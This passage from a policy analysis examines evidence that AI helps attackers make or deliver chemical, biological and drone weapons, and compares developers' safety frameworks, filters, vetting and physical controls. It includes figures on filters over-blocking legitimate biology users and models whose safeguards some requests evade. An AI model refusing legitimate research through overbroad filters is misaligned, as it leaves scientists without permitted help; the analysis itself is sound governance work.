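| Contagious disease | Moderate: one large laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins and 2025 models | Very weak: some former fighters open to mass-casualty weapons | Weak: AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria; misuse cases with no comparison group |
| Other biological and chemical agents | Weak: a ten-person laboratory pilot and written tests | Very weak: past attacks that predate modern AI | Weak: computer designs, mostly untested |
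| Conventional weapons carried by drones | Weak: simulations and one office flight, with no measure of uplift | Weak: reported misuse and interviews, mostly about other weapons | Moderate: aiming software in Ukraine, with no published size of effect |

Even the moderate ratings need qualification. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the reports from Ukraine come from a war in which many other things changed at the same time.

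The larger difficulty is that the two moderate ratings concern different attackers, novices for production and armies for delivery. No group has even moderate evidence for both, so nobody can show from measurements that AI helps a given group more with making a weapon than with delivering one. For armed groups, which have been among the most active users of both drones and chemical weapons, all three ratings are weak or very weak.

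There is almost no evidence on whether AI helps anyone deliver chemical or biological agents. The ratings in the middle row come almost entirely from work on the agents themselves.

Future attacks may supply some of the missing evidence. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen. It also studies the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack. Juelich co-wrote it, as did Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the sceptical 2024 review with Peppin. Falsifiable predictions are more useful than general warnings, particularly when they come from people who have been doubtful.

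The predictions cover cyber, biological and chemical terrorism but not conventional weapons. A chemical attack could test them and show whether AI had helped more with the agent or with its release. An attack with explosive drones would fall outside the predictions, even if it killed more people.

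## Where do safeguards and evaluations look, and where should they?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds for their models. All three cover biological and chemical weapons, but none has a threshold for targeting, drones or conventional weapons in general.

### What counts as a dangerous level of help

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

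OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the thresholds depend on expected harm, not on any particular skill. Google added a lower level in April 2026 for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attackers | Make or obtain a known weapon, and deploy it | Make a known biological or chemical threat | Gain enough help to add severe expected harm |
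| Stronger attackers | Design and deploy a new weapon without a leading specialist | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | No separate level |
| Baseline | AI models of 2023, for the higher threshold | Tools of 2021, for the lower threshold | No generative AI |
| Delivery | Part of both thresholds | Not mentioned in either threshold | Included, as "execution" |
| Conventional weapons | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

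An AI system can also reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by completing the whole production process without people. Google has no level for experts or states, although most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed said those groups were their main worry.

Delivery is less prominent in practice than the table suggests. Anthropic calls both of its thresholds "weapons production", and in its September 2026 summary of findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, it described the lower one as help to synthesise a known weapon. This wording may only be shorthand, but it fits the lack of biological tests for delivery that Anterola and colleagues found.

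Anthropic's policy mentions conventional weapons, listing "weapons development" among the fields where AI could threaten international security by automating the work of top research teams. But for now, Anthropic tests only whether AI can automate AI research.

OpenAI explains how it chooses which AI capabilities to track, so its omission is easier to judge. A capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must also be measurable, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and the outcome must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021.

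Deaths from explosive drones are impossible to remedy, and Drone-Bench suggests that the relevant skills are measurable. It is less clear that drones meet OpenAI's criteria for scale and novelty, because no single drone attack has come close to causing thousands of casualties and armies had armed drones long before 2021. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI brings it within reach of a different kind of attacker, and a small group with a large autonomous swarm would qualify. That seems enough to justify making drones at least a "research category", the status OpenAI gives nuclear and radiological weapons while it studies them.

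OpenAI may still change its list. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had started to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The reasons concerned cyberattacks, not weapons. As far as public reporting shows, no finished version had appeared by early December 2026.

### Anthropic's verdicts on its newest models

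In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. That month it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, which it judged, "with some uncertainty", to fall short of the higher threshold. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

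MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the verdict rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance were not good enough to replace a specialist. These exercises are a sensible way to test for that, but they take a lot of skilled people's time, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after 5.1. The newest automated test MCNAIR could find for the higher threshold dates from May 2026. It concerns RNA sequence design, so it covers only the start of a threshold that extends to dissemination.

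### Filters, and who gets past them

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is open only to approved users.

Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously when it launched the model in June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, and Anthropic warned that this would sometimes include harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% two months later to reduce false alarms. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

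Many vaccine researchers and toxicologists also work on those subjects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, a verification programme through which biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. The argument for vetting is that it compensates for the looser filter, because a filter assesses only the request, while vetting can also consider who is asking and why. When Anthropic (2026) first set out its plans for such a system in 2024, its two criteria were how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the work is.

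Vetting works better against novices than against experts. A beginner with no laboratory affiliation will probably fail it, but Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, would presumably have passed. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September threat report also involved working scientists. A company can turn away institutions it distrusts, but it can't easily tell which employee of a respectable one is dangerous. Vetting therefore suits the lower threshold well but is less suited to the higher one, which concerns well-qualified teams.

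Anthropic handles conventional weapons separately, through its general rules for users. Its safeguards blocked many of the requests from the Yemeni missile cell, and Anthropic reports that it used each of its September cases to strengthen them. Its scaling policy commits it to publish an analysis of chemical and biological risks whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. But it has made no such commitment about guidance software, so the policy does not require it to repeat its drone tests on the next model.

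### Controls outside the models

Governments and suppliers control some of the physical things an attacker needs. These controls work whether the attacker's instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

| Control | Purpose | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Keep dangerous genetic material from customers with no good reason to have it | A condition of US research funding under a 2024 framework, which a 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace; voluntary guidance in Britain; binding EU rules proposed in December 2025 |
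| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban chemical weapons and let inspectors check on listed chemicals | Binding treaty, with nearly every country a member |
| Limits on ingredients for explosives | Keep them from the general public and bring suspicious purchases to light | Binding in the EU since 2014, with tighter rules since 2021 |
| Drone registration and remote identification | Connect a drone to its operator | Binding in the US and EU, with exceptions for some small drones |
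| Ban on arming civilian drones | Make an armed drone illegal before anyone uses it | US federal law since 2018 |
| Counter-drone powers | Let the authorities stop a drone in flight | In the US, four federal departments, joined by trained state and local police under a law of December 2025 |

In DNA screening, the supplier checks the customer and whether the ordered sequence is a cause for concern. The American framework applied to researchers who buy DNA with federal money, not directly to the companies that sell it, so it did little about private buyers who chose a supplier that did not screen.

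Chemical controls have a different gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists are most useful for substances with few peaceful uses, but chlorine, which al-Qaeda in Iraq used as a weapon, has many. A US programme set security standards for sites with dangerous chemicals, but Congress let it expire in July 2023.

Registration and identification rules help mainly with careless or reckless pilots, since a person planning an attack has no reason to comply, but they do make an unidentified drone near a stadium more suspicious. Counter-drone powers matter because the laws that protect aircraft and radio signals also protect drones, so an American police force with the right equipment could still break federal law by using it. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 removes that obstacle for officers with the required training, though legal permission doesn't provide the equipment or make it work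 against many drones at once.

American states have begun to regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also publish their frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

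SB 53 is more specific about delivery than OpenAI's thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people after a model gives expert-level help in the "creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That clause does not include conventional weapons. Another clause covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder if a person did it. This might apply to a model that flew a drone into a crowd by itself, but probably not to one that wrote the guidance software for somebody else to use. Most of the help people get from models at present is of the second kind.

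Both laws also let developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices meet the Californian law and a European code. The document covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Neither law requires a company whose framework has no tests for drone software to add any.

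### Too much attention to one virus?

In the TIME commentary *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) recall a 2023 White House briefing where Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought officials a container of test tubes with the ingredients for a pandemic. Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe and ideas about when and where to attack. The demonstration included delivery, but most of the testing since then has concerned the recipe.

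Hersman and Nelson argue that a model's results on pandemic viruses are a poor guide to whether it could help with other weapons, because making a chemical weapon or an explosive involves different technical steps. They complain that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but do not explain whether those models could help with a chemical or improvised explosive attack.

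OpenAI's framework contains a good example of what they object to. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results to judge chemical ability as well. (It does promise safeguards against both.)

One argument for focusing on biology is that if a company has few qualified testers, it makes sense to start with the danger that could kill the most people. This is a convincing reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that biological results predict chemical ones. Danzig's account of Aum suggests that chemical weapons depend less on hands-on skill than biological ones. If so, AI could become useful for chemical weapons first, and a warning based on biological tests would come too late.

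That warning matters less than it did for the lower thresholds, because developers have already added safeguards to their leading models. It now matters more whether those safeguards cover chemicals and explosives as well as they cover viruses, and there is little public evidence on that.

Hersman and Nelson also warn that somebody who tries AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum moved in the opposite order, from biological weapons to chemical ones. But their practical point holds whatever a group tries next. A company that notices a group asking about explosives may find out early that the group is dangerous.

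### Why the bottleneck may be the wrong place for a control

Both sides of that dispute tend to assume that safeguards belong wherever AI adds the most risk. That would follow if all controls worked equally well, but they don't. The risk that a control removes is roughly

R × d × (1 − a)

where R is the risk that a kind of AI help adds, d is the share of harmful requests that the control stops, and a is the share of those people who find equally good help elsewhere.

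Suppose help with production adds 10 units of risk and help with delivery adds 4. A filter on production stops 30% of harmful requests, but half the people it stops turn to an open-weight model that is just as good. A filter on delivery stops 80%, and only a tenth of the people it stops find a substitute. The delivery filter removes 2.9 units of risk and the production filter removes 1.5, even though help with production adds more risk. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

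The formula also leaves out the innocent people a filter blocks, who can far outnumber the attackers it stops when attackers are rare. Suppose a million people ask a model advanced biology questions and ten of them want to hurt someone. A filter that stops nine of the ten and 1% of the others blocks about 10,000 innocent people, more than 1,000 for each attacker it stops. If misuse looked different enough from legitimate use for the filter to block only 0.01% of innocent people, it would block about 100.

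Misuse is hard to recognise in biology questions, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need to know the same things about a virus. Anthropic cut its blocks by 85% after coming to see that many as unnecessary. Sending a request to a weaker model disrupts the user's work less than refusing it, and vetting reduces the disruption further for established laboratories. Students, small companies and researchers in poorer countries may find it harder to prove who they are.

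Open-weight models also limit what these filters can achieve. All 13 that Reflection compared outscored the typical expert on laboratory questions. A filter on a leading model therefore blocks only the help that the model gives beyond what people can already get from models they can download. For a novice, that extra help may be small. It could be more important for the higher threshold, if leading models reach it before open-weight models do.

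When Google decides whether to release a model, it may treat the risk the model adds as low if another public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. Anthropic now also gives some weight to what its competitors do, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company still commits to its existing chemical and biological protections whatever they do. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's policy requires approval from its board and from the trust that helps govern the company.

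*Drone software.* Some suspicious requests are fairly easy to recognise, since few civilians need a drone that steers itself into a moving vehicle. But most of the underlying skills are ordinary robotics. Farmers, film crews and rescue teams all use drones that navigate, recognise objects and follow people. A narrow filter would barely affect these users, but it would leave most of the help that attackers could use available. Broadening it would obstruct a large legal industry. Armed forces and their suppliers also have lawful reasons to ask, and vetting might work well for them because they are easy to identify.

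Open-weight models are a smaller problem for drones than for biology, at least for now. In Anthropic's strike simulation, the best open-weight model did far worse than the best closed one, so filters on the leading models may hold back more drone help than biology help. But this protection is fragile because anyone can copy a finished guidance program and run it without the model that wrote it. A drone filter therefore has to work before the software exists, whereas a biology filter can intervene each time a novice gets stuck in the laboratory.

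Physical controls do better on all of these tests. Few private buyers have a good reason to want explosives or the genetic material of a dangerous virus, so checking buyers inconveniences few people, and nobody can download either one. For a small cell with drones, explosives are probably a better point of control than software, even if AI's main contribution is the software. For a novice trying to make a virus, an order for DNA reveals more than a question to an AI model. Coverage has to be broad, because one supplier that doesn't check buyers can undo the work of many that do. These controls don't restrain a state, which can make its own explosives and DNA.

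### Tests that proposals call for

Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for chemical weapons and explosives to show whether a model's ability in those areas has moved ahead of its ability in biology. Companies can't easily design such tests alone because they lack classified knowledge of how real groups and states work. Governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson therefore propose partnerships in which people with security clearances from both sides share this information.

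The same arrangement may be the only way to test AI's effect on the delivery of chemical and biological agents. Peppin and colleagues asked researchers to examine the whole chain, and a test of its last steps would have to measure whether AI improves a person's plan for using an agent as well as for making one. Publishing the questions or the best answers would be dangerous, so outsiders would probably have to take the result on trust.

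Drones present no such problem, because researchers can safely have people build software that follows a volunteer around an office, as Andon Labs did. Adding a comparison group that works without AI would measure how much AI improves a delivery skill, which no public study has yet done. Anthropic has also called for tests of whether AI helps people obtain materials and parts. These would show whether the physical limits that now hold back small groups are likely to last.

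Outside review would help with all of these tests, since companies currently evaluate their own models. Anthropic plans to have independent reviewers publish comments on its risk reports, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing them. But its policy requires a full review only if the trust requests one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. Crossing the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons would not by itself trigger a full review.
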